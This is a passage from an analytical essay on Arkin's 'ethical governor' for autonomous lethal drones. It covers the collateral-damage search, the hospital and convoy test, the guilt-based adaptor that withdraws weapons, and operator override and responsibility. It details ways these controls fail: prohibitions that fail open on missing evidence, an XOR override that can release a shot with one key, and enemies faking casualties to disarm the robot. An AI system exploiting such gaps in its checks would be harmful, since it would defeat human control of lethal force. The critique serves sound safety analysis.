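The laws of war require a judgement about whether civilian harm would be excessive. The prototype replaces that judgement with a search and a table, leaving aside whether a computer could make it. The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each release point from which that weapon would succeed, the estimator checks the prohibitions again and then calculates the "carnage", a combination of damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and enemy fighters. It keeps the release point with the least carnage. If that carnage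 is too high for a target of this importance, or if every point violates a prohibition, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again, and the search fails if no weapons are left.

Arkin and colleagues gave each weapon a set of hypothetical figures. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they are:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
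|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table sets how much collateral damage the governor tolerates. A person assigns each target a level of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the governor looks up the most damage it may accept:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated |
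|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The team calls these values "purely hypothetical", so they shouldn't be read as a proposal for real missions, but the form of the table matters whatever values it contains. At level 5, the table forbids nothing. Since "high" has no upper limit, a target of the highest importance would justify any number of civilian deaths that the prohibitions didn't rule out. Under the treaty test, even a very large military advantage can be too small to justify the harm. A designer could fix this by adding a category of extreme damage that is forbidden at every level. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, so the table distinguishes four degrees of necessity rather than five.

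The order in which the estimator tries weapons also matters. It minimises carnage among the release points for one weapon, but it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result and doesn't compare the others. Suppose a large bomb would kill one bystander and a missile would kill none. If the table allows one death and the estimator tries the bomb first, it selects the bomb and never tries the missile. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the governor has to find a weapon that is sufficient for the target but does no more damage than necessary. A search that started with the least harmful weapon and moved to more harmful ones only when necessary would be closer to that description and to the principle of double intention.

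### The convoy near the hospital

The second published test shows how the search works. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, with a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Military necessity is set at level 2, so the governor permits no more than low collateral damage.

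Attacking the convoy violates none of the prohibitions checked in the first round, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The estimator then tries release points for the GBU-12. It rejects one because the bomb would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and others because the bomb would damage the apartment building. No prohibition protects the apartments, but damage to them would exceed the level 2 limit. The estimator then finds a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill someone in the taxi. No release point would remove all risk to civilians, and one possible death counts as low collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

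By the team's own figures, the Hellfires might have spared the taxi. Their non-combatant radius is 20 feet, so the occupants would be outside it unless a missile landed almost beside them. One Hellfire has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but four have a chance of

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

if the missiles succeed or fail independently. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90%. The search never presents that choice, though, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point.

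The governor also protects the cemetery and the hospital differently in the two tests. The cemetery prohibition depends on how close the target is to the cemetery, while the governor protects the hospital by checking what each bomb would damage. The convoy is close to the hospital, so if the programmers had written the hospital's prohibition in the same form, the governor might well have refused to attack the convoy with any weapon. The two descriptions of the law don't require this difference, so it comes from how the programmers chose to encode them.

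### What the two demonstrations can show

The controller in the tests was set to attack every enemy target it identified, so it was useful for proposing impermissible attacks for the governor to check. The tests show that the parts of the governor work together. Assertions reach the interpreter, a prohibition stops an attack, and the estimator can reject one release point and find another. This is a reasonable result for a prototype meant to demonstrate feasibility.

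The two scenarios can't show how often the governor would be right. The team wrote them, along with the constraints, the weapon figures and the maps, and knew what answer it wanted in each case. Even with two randomly chosen scenarios, a governor that made the wrong decision half the time would get both right one time in four (0.5 × 0.5).

The test scenarios also assumed accurate target discrimination and gave the governor the necessary facts up front, as Dennis and Fisher point out. They found the same pattern in other machine-ethics prototypes, where the evidence was either very simple or supplied ready-made from outside. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise observes that classification comes before any decision under the coded rules, and that even people find it extremely hard in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

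Arkin responds by restricting the missions. He told Weng that designers should encode only the laws relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and that armed forces should use such robots in high-intensity war between states, not in counter-insurgency. These limits make a robot less likely to misjudge who is a fighter. But there are still hospitals and taxis in a war between states, and a test of the governor should include some that are missing from the map.

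### When evidence is missing

Suppose doctors set up a tent clinic last week in a field that the drone's map still shows as empty, and the drone's sensors don't recognise the tents. The evidence generator then produces no assertion that the target is near a medical facility. The technical report doesn't specify how the interpreter treats a condition when the blackboard has no assertion about it, but logic programs commonly treat such a condition as false.

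Arkin applies the closed-world assumption to the constraint set, so a gap there means that the robot has no permission to fire. The interpreter applies the same assumption to evidence, and the effect then depends on where the missing assertion appears in the formula. If D is missing, or an obligation lacks the evidence it needs, that term counts as false and the drone holds fire. But the prohibitions are negated, so if the assertion about the clinic is missing, its prohibition counts as false, ¬F becomes true, and the attack goes ahead. Engineers call this failing open, because the check allows an action when it lacks the information to stop it.

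The proportionality search also misses the clinic because it relies on the same map and sensors, so it counts no damage to the building and no casualties among the patients. If nothing else were nearby, the governor would record the attack as causing no collateral damage, which the table permits even at level 1.

A programmer could make the prohibition fail safe by reversing its condition. Instead of

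TargetNearMedicalFacility

the logical form would be

NOT AreaClearOfMedicalFacilities

The second version needs positive evidence that there is no clinic. If that evidence is missing, "AreaClearOfMedicalFacilities" is false, the prohibition applies, and the drone holds fire. The evidence generator could produce the assertion only after, for example, a recent survey of everything within range of the bomb.

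This would make the drone less useful, since staff would need to survey large areas repeatedly for every kind of protected place. The change deals with missing evidence, but the evidence could still be false. If a survey missed a clinic in an unmarked tent, the generator would assert that the area was clear and the attack would go ahead.

The age of the information matters too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal interlock for military systems that denies attacks outside the mission plan. When communications fail, the interlock relies on its last snapshot of data, but only while the snapshot is valid under set limits. A similar limit of one week on the governor's map would stop a drone from using last month's data, but the drone could still attack near a clinic that had opened that morning.

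### The hospital and the bomb's two radii

Another problem, which complete information wouldn't solve, is how the governor protects people inside a hospital. In the convoy test, the rejected release point violated the prohibition because the hospital lay inside the area of structural damage. For the GBU-12, that area has a radius of 500 feet, but civilians may become casualties within 2,000 feet.

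If the bomb lands 600 feet from a hospital, the building is outside the 500-foot circle, so the prohibition doesn't apply. But the patients are well inside the 2,000-foot circle. The structural circle covers only

(500 / 2,000)² = 1/16

of the area in which the team's own figures put civilians at risk.

The smaller circle can be defended on legal grounds, because the constraint forbids making hospitals the object of attack, and a bomb aimed at a convoy 600 feet away isn't aimed at the hospital. On this view, the prohibition protects the building and leaves the proportionality search to protect the patients from the wider effects. At level 2, that search would stop the bomb if the estimator counts people indoors, because casualties in a full hospital would exceed the "low" collateral damage allowed. At level 5, the table allows high collateral damage, so neither test would stop the bomb.

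It is unclear whether the estimator counted people indoors. The written account of the convoy test gives no distances, but the radii limit them. If the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, and one such impact point was within 500 feet of the hospital, then the hospital was at most 1,500 feet from the convoy. The final release point could have kept the patients outside the 2,000-foot casualty radius only if the hospital was also more than 1,000 feet from the convoy and the bomb landed on the far side of the convoy from the hospital. Otherwise the patients were inside that radius, and the estimator left them out when it found that civilian casualties would be low.

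A stricter prohibition could use the 2,000-foot radius for hospitals. The governor would then never select the GBU-12 against a convoy within 1,000 feet of a hospital, and would have to try the Hellfires instead. The radii are invented, so these distances don't apply to real bombs, but a designer with real figures would still have to decide which radius each prohibition should use.

### What became of the design

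The project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept, never intended for field use, though he hoped others would take up its core ideas. He told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design, and that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects.

There appears to be no public record of any military fielding the governor. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a survey of software for American autonomous combat aircraft, describes software that proposes actions and a human operator who authorises lethal force. One of the systems, Shield AI's Hivemind, has independent monitors that keep the aircraft within predefined safety limits. These monitors resemble a governor in structure, but Mako describes no component that checks each shot against the laws of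 war.

Some weapons appear to operate with less supervision than that. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The drones' maker said that AI identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By that description, people limit the attack by choosing an area, which corresponds to the governor's kill zone without the governor's other tests.

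*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) treats the ethical governor as one of its closest forerunners and lists recent designs that combine learned estimates of risk with symbolic rules about obligations. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically using the existing laws of war, and that some settings, such as the sea, pose easier ethical problems than a crowded city. Training would replace the governor's hand-written constraints, so operators would lose the record of which rule stopped an attack.

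*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, by Shim and Arkin of Arkin's laboratory, adapts the design for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. The disease can weaken a patient's control of the facial muscles and leave the face blank, so carers may misread the patient's feelings and show less respect. A robot observes their meetings and intervenes when either person's dignity is at risk.

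The new governor keeps the evidence generator and the blackboard, but it monitors two people instead of the robot's proposed actions. It also has to choose what the robot should do, since removing an action wouldn't help. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with an extra field for the response it triggers. Four prohibitions cover yelling, foul language, interrupting and staying too quiet. Two obligations require the patient to stay until the end of the session and both people to be safe. If several rules apply at once, safety comes first, and the robot says it thinks the situation isn't safe and asks both people to stop.

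An obligation in the military governor applies to the robot and gives it a reason to fire, whereas the obligation to stay in the healthcare version applies to the patient. Its condition becomes true when he breaks the obligation by leaving his seat, so the healthcare software handles prohibitions and obligations in the same way, as conditions that trigger an intervention.

Shim and Arkin also deal explicitly with some kinds of missing input. If the microphone picks up too little of the patient's voice for too long, the evidence generator asserts that he is quiet, and the robot tries to draw him into the conversation. If the seat sensor detects nobody for longer than a set time, the generator asserts that he has left. The delay is needed because the sensor can briefly lose a patient who only shifts his weight. The robot would still treat a broken microphone as a silent patient, but the result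 would be an unnecessary question or a badly timed joke.

An occupational therapy expert reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot wouldn't seem to blame patients. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's project page, describes a later version on a humanoid robot. The researchers showed videos of its interventions to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. In February 2017, Arkin told Weng that his team was running tests with older people and hoped to work with Parkinson's patients in the final year of the grant.

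## Limits built into each behaviour, and a guilt variable that withdraws weapons

The governor judges each proposal after the controller has finished it. Arkin designed two other components to work alongside the governor. Ethical behavioural control puts limits inside the behaviours, so that fewer unlawful proposals reach the governor. The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot after an attack has done more harm than expected.

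### Ethical behavioural control

Briggs extends the comparison with Watt's steam engine. A governor restrains an engine that has too much steam, and ethical behavioural control means not shovelling in so much coal to begin with. His slides give Arkin's condition as

{∀ s_j | β_i(s_j) → (r_ij ∉ R_l-unethical)}

Here r_ij is behaviour β_i's response to stimulus s_j, and R_l-unethical is the set of individual lethal responses that violate the constraint set C. The condition requires that no behaviour on the robot return an unethical lethal response to any stimulus.

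If every behaviour has the limits built in, none of them proposes an unlawful shot. The governor then has fewer attacks to suppress, and the planner has fewer interruptions. The robot also gains some protection against mistakes in the governor. If a programmer leaves the rule about hospitals out of the governor's database, the same rule inside the firing behaviour could still stop the shot. This helps less if both components use the same map and perception software.

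The condition is hard to meet because it applies to one stimulus at a time, while the lawfulness of a shot depends on the whole situation. The stimulus (combatant, 0.92) is the same whether the man stands 300 metres from a clinic or 60. A firing behaviour that receives only this stimulus must fire in both cases or in neither, so it can satisfy the condition only by never firing. To make the behaviour useful, the designer must also give it the positions of the clinic and every other protected place. Each firing behaviour then needs most of the evidence that the governor collects.

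### Permissible behaviours that combine badly

Even if every behaviour meets the condition, the overt response can be unlawful, because the coordination function K combines the behaviours' responses afterwards. Suppose the depot robot faces due north and a fighter stands at a bearing of 20 degrees. The firing behaviour returns "aim 20 degrees to the right of the hull's heading and fire". Meanwhile, the "avoid obstacles" behaviour detects a lorry on the left and returns "turn the hull 15 degrees to the right". K passes on both commands. If the hull turns before the gun fires, the shot leaves at a bearing of 35 degrees, towards a mechanic mending the fence.

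The shot alone would have hit a lawful target, and the turn alone is permissible because it is non-lethal. Both behaviours satisfy Arkin's condition, but together they kill the mechanic. Making the gun hold its aim while the hull turns would fix this fault. The designer still has to foresee each harmful combination, however, and ten behaviours have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

The limits do carry over in some special cases. If K selects one behaviour's response and discards the others, the overt response is always one that a single behaviour proposed. The robot could then drive or shoot but not do both at once. If a constraint limits a total, such as the number of houses damaged, the designer can divide the limit among the behaviours. With a limit of four houses and two firing behaviours, each may damage two. The total stays within the limit, but the robot can no longer take a lawful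 shot that would damage three houses.

So a check on the combined response is still necessary. In a passage from his 2009 book that Briggs quotes, Arkin describes his ideas on behavioural control as "just that: initial thoughts", and expects the method to need more research before anyone can use it generally.

### What raises the guilt variable

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a working prototype of the other component. The adaptor's design covers two periods. After a mission, it would review what went wrong and add new prohibitions to C. If the robot had mistaken a farmer for a fighter, it could also raise the threshold τ for "combatant". Arkin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they had not yet implemented this after-action part.

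The prototype covers the mission itself. It keeps one running number, V_guilt, which can rise when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot's conduct, or when the robot registers a discrepancy through its own damage assessment. This assessment starts automatically after every use of lethal force. It covers noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings, using the robot's sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other available intelligence.

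The adaptor compares the result with the forecast that the governor's collateral damage estimator made before the attack. If d_i is the observed damage of type i, d̂_i the forecast and t_i a tolerance, guilt accrues when

d_i − d̂_i > t_i

With a tolerance of zero, noncombatant casualties add guilt only if they exceed the robot's forecast, even by one. If someone in the taxi had died in the governor's convoy test, the damage would have matched the forecast, so self-assessment would have added no guilt.

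If the estimator forecasts too little harm, guilt rises after the attack, and if it forecasts too much, the governor blocks lawful attacks. But the governor's table sets no upper limit on damage at the highest level of military necessity. An overestimate at that level does not block the attack and keeps guilt low, so only human criticism can raise it.

### The formula and the cut-off

Arkin and Ulam took the formula from Smits and De Boeck, two psychologists who modelled how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In the psychologists' version, the logarithm of the odds of feeling guilty equals a weight times the difference between the situation's power to induce guilt and the person's threshold for it. Arkin and Ulam dropped the logarithm and the probability, and used the rest as an amount of guilt. Their notation reuses β and τ for other quantities. With h and u in their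 place, the amount that robot i accrues in situation j is

Guilt_ij = a_j (h_j − θ_i)

h_j = σ_1 h_j1 + σ_2 h_j2 + σ_3 h_j3 + σ_4 h_j4 + u

The terms are:

- a_j, a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. The test scenarios used 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.
- θ_i, a guilt threshold that somebody sets for each robot before the mission.
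- h_j1 to h_j4, the four kinds of harm: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows, and structural damage beyond what it allows.
- σ_1 to σ_4, the weights of those harms.
- u, an amount that comes from operator input.

The adaptor adds each result to V_guilt, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides the system. Once it passes a maximum, this rule applies:

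IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø

In this line, ø stands for the empty set, not the null response, so only non-lethal responses remain permissible. The robot can stay in the field for reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed its conduct, unless there is an override.

The formula gives a negative result when h_j is smaller than θ_i. With θ_i at 10, h_j at 5 and a_j at 0.75, an attack that did some harm would lower the guilt total by 3.75, although guilt is never supposed to fall in this design. Counting negative results as zero would fix this.

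The other problem is the weight for friendly casualties, which Arkin and Ulam set at infinity so that a single one raises guilt to its maximum. When there are none, the formula multiplies zero by infinity. In the floating-point arithmetic that most processors use, the result is "not a number", and testing whether it exceeds a limit always returns false. A program that copied the formula literally would therefore disarm the robot only if a friendly casualty occurred. The prototype did disarm its robot, so its code must have avoided the problem, perhaps by using a very large finite weight.

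### The rotorcraft demonstration

In the MissionLab test, a simulated unmanned rotorcraft patrolled between two kill zones, carrying GBU guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each weapon was in a separate class with its own guilt threshold, lower for the more destructive weapons. When V_guilt exceeds a class's threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. The maximum guilt level, which disables every weapon, was 100. Military necessity was medium, so a_j was 0.75. Arkin and colleagues stress that all these values are arbitrary placeholders.

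In the first kill zone the rotorcraft attacked an enemy unit with a GBU, having forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then found that the bomb had killed two noncombatants, and the rotorcraft itself detected that a civilian building nearby was badly damaged. The adaptor scored the attack as follows:

| Harm | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
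| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Excess noncombatant casualties | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Excess structural damage | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The contributions add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. The calculation contains neither θ_i nor u, so both were apparently zero. V_guilt now exceeded the threshold for the bombs, and the adaptor switched them off. The missiles stayed available, so their threshold was at least 57.75.

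In the second kill zone the rotorcraft therefore had to use Hellfires. The attack again caused more noncombatant casualties than forecast, and V_guilt reached 100. The adaptor then switched off all the remaining weapons, including the chain gun.

The value of 1 for excess casualties is the size of the forecast error, one step from no harm to low harm, rather than the number of deaths, which was two. The adaptor, however, defines excess as harm beyond what military necessity allows. If the target's necessity was medium like the mission's, the governor's table would have allowed medium damage, so low damage would not have exceeded the limit. Both excess terms would then be zero, and the two deaths would have added 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points instead of 57.75. A designer therefore has to decide whether guilt should increase with forecast errors or with excessive harm.

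The weights also reflect priorities that the laws of war don't contain. One friendly casualty disarms the robot at once. Each civilian death within the permitted level adds one point before scaling, so at medium necessity it would take 134 such deaths to push V_guilt past 100, even if the adaptor counted them all. Distinction and proportionality exist to protect civilians, though an armed force also has good reasons to stop a robot that hits its own soldiers.

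Military necessity also counts twice, because the governor already allows more damage when a target is important and a_j then reduces the resulting guilt. The first attack would have produced 77 points of guilt on a low-necessity mission and 38.5 on a high-necessity one. Exceeding the maximum would take two such attacks at low or medium necessity and three at high necessity.

### Delay, faulty assessments and false alarms

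The adaptor can't prevent the first mistake, because it responds only after somebody or something has registered the harm. In the demonstration, noncombatants were killed or injured in both attacks before the adaptor withdrew the last weapon. Assessment also takes time. If the rotorcraft had met its second target before the ground forces reported, it would still have had its bombs. A designer could withhold each weapon class until its last use had been assessed, but this would make the robot slower.

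The increase in guilt depends just as much on who is there to observe the harm. The rotorcraft detected the damaged building, but soldiers nearby reported the deaths. With no friendly forces in the area, as is often the case where drones operate, the system would have counted only the building, and guilt would have risen by 0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

Worse, the assessment can repeat the error that caused the harm. If the perception software classifies three farmers as combatants and the robot kills them, the same software may classify the bodies as dead combatants, and the adaptor then registers a successful attack. Unless a person reports what happened, the adaptor works less well when the robot shot the wrong people than when it identified its target correctly but misjudged the blast.

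Withdrawing the larger weapons doesn't correct misidentification either, because a robot that can't tell farmers from fighters is still dangerous with a chain gun. V_guilt combines all kinds of error into one total, so it doesn't show whether the map, the classifier or the blast estimate was at fault. The after-action review was meant to find the cause. The robot itself continues with the same constraints and the same τ.

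An advantage of the design is that the adaptor can only tighten limits during a mission. A false report or a badly chosen weight might make it withdraw weapons too soon or too late, but can't permit a shot that the governor would block. Arkin and colleagues emphasise that the system becomes steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain, and argue that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" is better than one with no such mechanism. That seems right as far as civilians near the target are concerned.

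A false alarm also lasts for the rest of the mission unless an operator overrides it. If a commander reports two dead noncombatants and a medic later finds that both were fighters, V_guilt doesn't come down. An enemy who knew about the adaptor could try to disarm the robot by faking casualties or by keeping civilians out of sight near likely targets. Disarming the robot might also leave the soldiers or villagers it was guarding without protection. The designers accepted these drawbacks to make the robot more restrained. That choice is defensible, but the size of the drawbacks depends on weights that nobody has calibrated.

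### Whether "guilt" is more than a counter

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains why he borrows from the psychology of emotion. He cites Colin Allen and colleagues, who suggest that a machine may need emotions at some level to be truly ethical. He also complains that most researchers in machine ethics had ignored the moral emotions, although roboticists had worked on other emotions for years, including his own laboratory for Sony's entertainment robots.

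Arkin chose guilt because psychologists associate it with constructive change, and he and his colleagues wanted a robot that would alter its behaviour after a harmful act. They distinguish guilt, in which a person condemns a particular act and can try to do better next time, from shame, in which a person condemns himself.

V_guilt is a number that rises when harm exceeds a forecast, and the software switches off weapons when the number passes a limit. Renaming it "excess damage score" would leave the software's behaviour unchanged. Arkin and colleagues accept part of this objection, stating that the word "guilt" refers only to a variable and doesn't imply that the robot has any inner sense of guilt.

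In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose that a robot's morality should rest on internal values that arise from its own body, and that its moral principles should develop through interaction with its surroundings and other agents. The adaptor meets neither condition, because a designer set its weights and the robot's experience cannot change them. That may be an advantage in a weapon, since a commander can read four fixed weights before a mission but would find it much harder to inspect values that a robot had developed for itself.

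The adaptor can be useful without real guilt, but it is unclear how much the psychology contributed to it. Arkin and Ulam removed the probability from Smits and De Boeck's model, and the demonstration apparently set the personal threshold to zero. This left a weighted sum with a cut-off, which an engineer could have written without drawing on psychology. Guilt was attractive because it attaches to a particular act, but the adaptor's total doesn't record which act went wrong or why.

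Arkin kept working with the idea outside the military. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how a robot could reconcile the different answers given by ethical frameworks. In this project, moral emotions help determine which answer the robot follows, a larger role than switching off weapons.

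## Operator authorisation and override

In Arkin's design, the governor and the adaptor run without human involvement at the moment of firing. Operators exercise control through the responsibility advisor, a program that shows them what they are authorising before a mission and manages any override during it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe the design and a partial prototype, which they added to MissionLab.

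The advisor is meant to make clear who is responsible when the robot acts unethically, whether after a person overrides its limits or, without an override, because the constraint set was deficient or someone applied it wrongly.

### What the operator accepts before a mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The advisor checks these against a server that stands in for the US military's information network.
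2. The operator selects a mission from a library that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain text. The operator confirms each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws of war that apply to them.
4. The advisor shows, in the same way, any prohibitions that are new or different since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

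Obligations get the most attention because they alone can justify a shot and they change with every mission. In the full design, their explanations must show how the robot establishes military necessity, identifies combatants and keeps its response proportionate. The operator can also read what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions.

Operators learn the standing prohibitions from the laws of war in training, and must accept any later change to them in writing. This saves time, but an operator with up-to-date training sees none of these prohibitions before the flight, so she signs for rules she may not have read for months.

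The operator accepts plain-text descriptions of the constraints, but the governor runs their logical forms, which may not match the descriptions. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need an exact copy of the constraints in force at the time as well as the operator's signature.

Arkin's team tested the prototype with an experimenter playing a naive user. The first mission was the funeral in the cemetery, which the team based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a Taliban gathering. The advisor displayed a message that the mission obliged the robot to fire on its targets but prohibited fire on targets near cultural property. The second mission came from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding one, and the pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man. For this mission, the advisor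 displayed the rules on prisoners of war.

In both cases the software retrieved the right text. The user was an experimenter who knew what the screens should contain, so the test couldn't show whether a soldier would read the text, understand it or decide differently because of it. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to find out whether the advisor improves compliance with the laws of war.

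### Stopping a shot and releasing one

An operator can stop a shot that the governor has allowed, or release one that it has refused. Both kinds of override act on a variable called permission to fire, which the governor normally controls. The four combinations are:

| Governor | Operator | Result | Authorisation required | Does the formal guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No override | Weapon can't fire | None | Yes |
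| Refuses | Releases the shot | Weapon can fire | Two people, with separate codes | No |
| Allows | No override | Weapon can fire | The acceptance given before the mission | Yes |
| Allows | Stops the shot | Weapon can't fire | One operator, at once | Yes |

The operator can order a stop without involving a second person or giving a reason that the software recognises, and the guarantee still holds because every non-lethal response is permissible. But the stop only works while the operator has a link to the robot. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin lists the need to keep working when communications fail as one of the pressures towards autonomy. The stop is therefore least dependable in one of the situations that autonomous weapons are supposed to handle.

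To release a shot that would violate any prohibitions, the operator must first go through each one, with an explanation and, on request, the relevant law. Two people with authority must then send valid messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the robot's own platform. Arkin's team suggests the operator and their immediate superior. The system logs the release and immediately notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. If the operator has taken direct control of the weapon, the team also advises a double trigger pull, in which the first pull brings up a warning and the second fires.

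Requiring two keys protects against accidents and against one person acting alone, but it protects less well against a bad order, because the holder of the second key can put pressure on the holder of the first.

The case for ever releasing the system from the laws of war comes from Walzer, who argues that a leader facing an "imminent catastrophe" may have to break them and must then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues insist that only people may make that decision, and say it may be wise to leave the release out of the design so that the system can only err towards holding fire.

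Walzer's argument doesn't cover a more ordinary use of the release, which is to permit a lawful shot that the constraint set C forbids. For example, the cemetery prohibition might block a lawful shot at soldiers firing mortars from among the graves. Two officers who released that shot would break a constraint without breaking the law. If the designer removes the release, officers can't use it to commit a crime, but they also can't use it to correct the programmer's mistake.

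With releases in the design, the formal guarantee has to change to:

In every situation S_j that the robot can perceive, its actuators receive either a response in P_permissible(S_j) or a response containing a shot that two authorised people have released.

The earlier proof still applies unless someone releases a shot. Releasing a shot makes the second half of the statement true even if the shot is unlawful, so the mathematics no longer restricts it. For that shot, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and the people who released it take full responsibility. Protection against an unlawful shot then depends on their judgement and on their knowing that their names are logged.

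The way the team combines the two kinds of override also creates a risk. Its table uses the "exclusive or" function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override

Suppose the governor allows a shot at the man by the depot fence. The operator sees him throw down his rifle and presses the override, which makes the final permission false. A second later the perception software also registers the surrender, and the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, the formula gives

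false XOR true = true

and the weapon can fire at a man who has surrendered. The operator's attempt to stop the shot has become a release, with only one key. Elsewhere the team describes a stop as setting the permission to false, which would avoid this if the setting stayed in place. Separate inputs would make the intention explicit:

final permission = (governor's permission OR two-key release) AND NOT stop

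Here a stop always wins, whatever the governor does afterwards.

In the team's design, the operator can release one or more prohibitions. If two officers release the clinic rule to let the robot hit one mortar crew, and nobody restores it, the governor will check later targets against a version of C without that rule. The robot could then fire near the clinic again without anyone using a key. To limit a release to one shot, the software would have to tie it to a particular target and cancel it after a short time.

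### Sparrow's objection and Arkin's reply

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* that any use of fully autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. As Arkin and colleagues summarise it, his argument starts from the requirement that someone must be responsible for a possible war crime. The commanding officer is the obvious candidate, but Sparrow thinks holding an officer responsible for the machine's decision would be unjust to both the officer and the people killed. He accepts that robots may one day tell war crimes from legitimate force, so better targeting alone doesn't answer his objection.

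The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that blaming the operator might be unfair if the machine learns, because the operator can no longer predict what it will do and so lacks the control that would justify the blame. He calls the result a "responsibility gap".

Arkin's team replies first that armed forces already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships. People don't generally consider these weapons unethical. They object to anti-personnel mines because mines can't discriminate, not because nobody is responsible for them. The comparison supports Arkin only up to a point. An officer who switches on a Phalanx has a good idea of what it will shoot at, but an officer who sends out a robot is less able to predict this the more kinds of target and setting the robot has to deal with.

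The main reply is that the design can make responsibility explicit in advance. Commanders approve missions, operators accept the obligations, and the people who write and translate the rules of engagement are responsible for the constraints. The constraints are symbols that a person can read, and they don't involve the kind of machine learning that worries Matthias. Only the adaptor may change them, and only between missions, and the advisor must then explain the change to the operator. The team argues that because people control everything the robot "believes", responsibility lies with those who designed, deployed and commanded it.

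This reply is convincing when the override releases a shot, because two people have read the rule and chosen to break it, which makes them at least as responsible as a soldier who pulls a trigger.

The case for blaming the operator is weaker when she overrides nothing. Suppose she accepts every constraint, including the prohibition on attacks near medical facilities, and the drone bombs a convoy beside a tent clinic that is missing from its map. If she knew the map was a month old, it is fair to blame her for sending the drone. If she had every reason to trust the map, she still agreed to answer for the mission when she signed, but that doesn't show she did anything wrong.

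An operator's prior agreement to accept responsibility could still matter for compensation. People often accept liability for harm that isn't their fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident, and an armed force could compensate victims on the same basis. But criminal punishment generally depends on what the accused intended, knew or should have known, and signing an agreement doesn't mean the operator had that knowledge. Prior acceptance therefore helps settle who must explain the harm and pay for it, but it can't make anyone criminally responsible for a killing that was unforeseeable.

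Perception widens the gap. Arkin's team keeps machine learning out of the ethical components, but the software that labels a figure "combatant" may well be a trained neural network, which the operator can't read the way she reads a constraint. Matthias's problem then applies to the robot's percepts. The operator has to accept an explanation of how the robot determines who is a combatant, but the team's list of responsible people doesn't separately include whoever approved that software.

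Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones might start hunting for them one by one. If one of these strikes is unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. An advisor could show exactly what the commander approved, but someone would still have to decide whether that approval covered a single tank parked beside a house.

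Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve all such problems, and point out that assigning responsibility for human war crimes is often daunting too. The comparison is fair, but an operator who accepts responsibility for other people's code and maps might reasonably want a better answer.

### The rules in force in December 2026

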